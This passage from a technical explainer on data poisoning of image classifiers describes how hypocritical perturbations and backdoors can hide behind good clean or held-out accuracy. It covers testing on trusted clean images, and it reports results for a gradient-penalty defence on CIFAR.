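As He and colleagues point out, a network trained on most earlier poisons does much better on its training images than on validation images, which can alert the developer. Hypocritical perturbations instead raise the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network, and Tao and colleagues warn that this could encourage people to deploy it.

However, compared with the unpoisoned network, the poisoned one had apparently learned far more of the features that help on clean images but fail under attack. Tao and colleagues repeated the random-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, using adversarially trained networks to make the perturbations. A new network trained on the mislabelled images scored 56.8% on ordinary test images when the perturbations came from the poisoned network and 27.5% when they came from the unpoisoned one.

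A small robust generalisation gap can also mislead. This gap is the difference between robust accuracy on training images and on new images from the same source, and a small one usually suggests that what the network learned also works on new images. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) studies how poisoning changes the gap.

Their theory starts from stability, the average change in the loss on an example when that example is replaced in the training set. If the change is small, so is the generalisation gap. Earlier stability bounds did not depend on the data distribution, so they were the same with and without poison. The new bounds for neural networks include R, the trained network's average adversarial loss on new data from the training distribution, raised to a power between 0 and 1. Hypocritical perturbations make the poisoned images easier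 to classify, which lowers R and therefore the bound. If the power were one half, for example, cutting R to a quarter would halve the bound.

Lowering the upper bound on the gap doesn't prove that the gap shrinks, so they also ran experiments. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a training budget of 4/255 and a poison budget of 8/255, and also poisoned the test images to imitate new data from the same source. Error-minimising noise, REM and hypocritical perturbations all narrowed the gap but lowered robust test accuracy, which was apparently measured on unpoisoned images. On CIFAR-100, stronger hypocritical perturbations narrowed the gap further and lowered robust accuracy further.

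Repairing the network could even make this sign look worse. On unpoisoned data, Wang, Liu and Gao found that the gap widens as the training budget rises.

The Gaussian model gives an extreme example of the same problem. If a developer trains on the poisoned data with a budget of 0.06 and holds some of those data out for testing, robust accuracy is nearly 100% on the held-out data but nearly zero on clean data. The held-out result is high because the strengthened weak features in those data survive an attack of 0.06.

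### Testing on trusted clean images

A developer therefore needs to measure robust accuracy on images that the poisoner could not have altered, such as photographs collected separately and labelled in-house. The developer should use a strong attack, for example AutoAttack, and compare the result with that of a similar network trained on data known to be clean.

A thousand test images are enough for this test. The standard error of a robust accuracy near 47% is then about 1.6 points, so a drop as large as the one on CIFAR-10, nearly 12 points, would be hard to attribute to chance. With 100 images the standard error is 5 points, and the same drop could more easily be chance.

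If no reference network exists, the developer could instead run the same attack on held-out images from the suspect dataset and on the trusted images. Much higher robust accuracy on the suspect images would suggest that they contain strengthened features, but it could also mean that the two sets differ in subject or difficulty.

The perturbation budget used to test robustness has to suit the network. After standard training, robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 is about zero with or without poison, so detecting a deferred poison would require testing with much smaller perturbations.

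A normal result doesn't rule out other kinds of poisoning. The average can hide damage to a single class, such as the poisoned ships in the randomised smoothing experiments, or to one chosen image. The test also reveals little about changes outside its budget. Backdoors are the clearest example, because a trusted test image doesn't contain the trigger and an attack limited to 8 levels can't add a bold patch.

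*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found that a backdoor can have little effect on clean accuracy. On MNIST, clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 points across all the classifiers and shares of poisoned data tested, while the trigger almost always produced the attacker's chosen answer. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the largest loss was 3.3 points, for a linear classifier with 20% of the data poisoned. The trigger still worked more than 99% of the time in that case.

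### Stronger regularisation against backdoors

Defending against backdoors can also lower clean accuracy. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied a defence that penalises networks whose loss is sensitive to small changes in the image. Training minimises

average of L(θ, x, y) + (κ/2) × average of ‖∇ₓL‖²,

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. The method is related to adversarial training, because a small ℓ2 attack of size ε raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖. Adversarial training therefore also penalises large gradients, but without squaring them.

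Granziol proves that raising κ reduces a model's capacity to fit its training data. The proof uses kernel ridge regression, a method that serves as a mathematical model of very wide networks. For one class of kernels, the model reproduces a pattern of frequency ω in proportion to

k / (k + λ + κω²),

where k measures how easily the model represents that pattern and λ is the ordinary regularisation. Suppose k = 1 and λ = 0.1 for both a coarse pattern with ω = 1 and a fine one with ω = 3. Without the penalty, the model reproduces 91% of each. With κ = 0.1, it reproduces 83% of the coarse pattern but only 50% of the fine one. The penalty applies equally to fine patterns that come from a poisoner and to those that help to classify clean images.

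Granziol poisoned 2% of the CIFAR training photographs, then trained a 110-layer network with different penalties. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then the attack's success rate.

| Penalty κ | 90 passes through the data | 450 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.85% / 82.10% | 84.19% / 88.18% |
| 30,000 | 79.18% / 71.96% | 82.28% / 81.99% |
| 100,000 | 75.17% / 6.63% | 79.05% / 70.68% |

After 90 passes, the strongest penalty almost eliminated the backdoor, and clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. Training five times as long recovered 3.9 of those points, but the attack's success rate rose to 71%.

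Granziol sees some improvement in the trade-off from longer training, but it looks small, because the strongest penalty after 450 passes gives almost the same pair of figures as the middle penalty after 90.

These poisons have wrong labels and a visible or geometric trigger, whereas hypocritical perturbations have neither, so the figures can't be used to predict what resisting a stability attack would take. Granziol also proves that a gradient penalty can't eliminate poisoning without sacrificing expressive power, and concludes that the same is true of every defence. The proof doesn't cover other defences, such as finding and removing the poisoned images, and these might not require that sacrifice.
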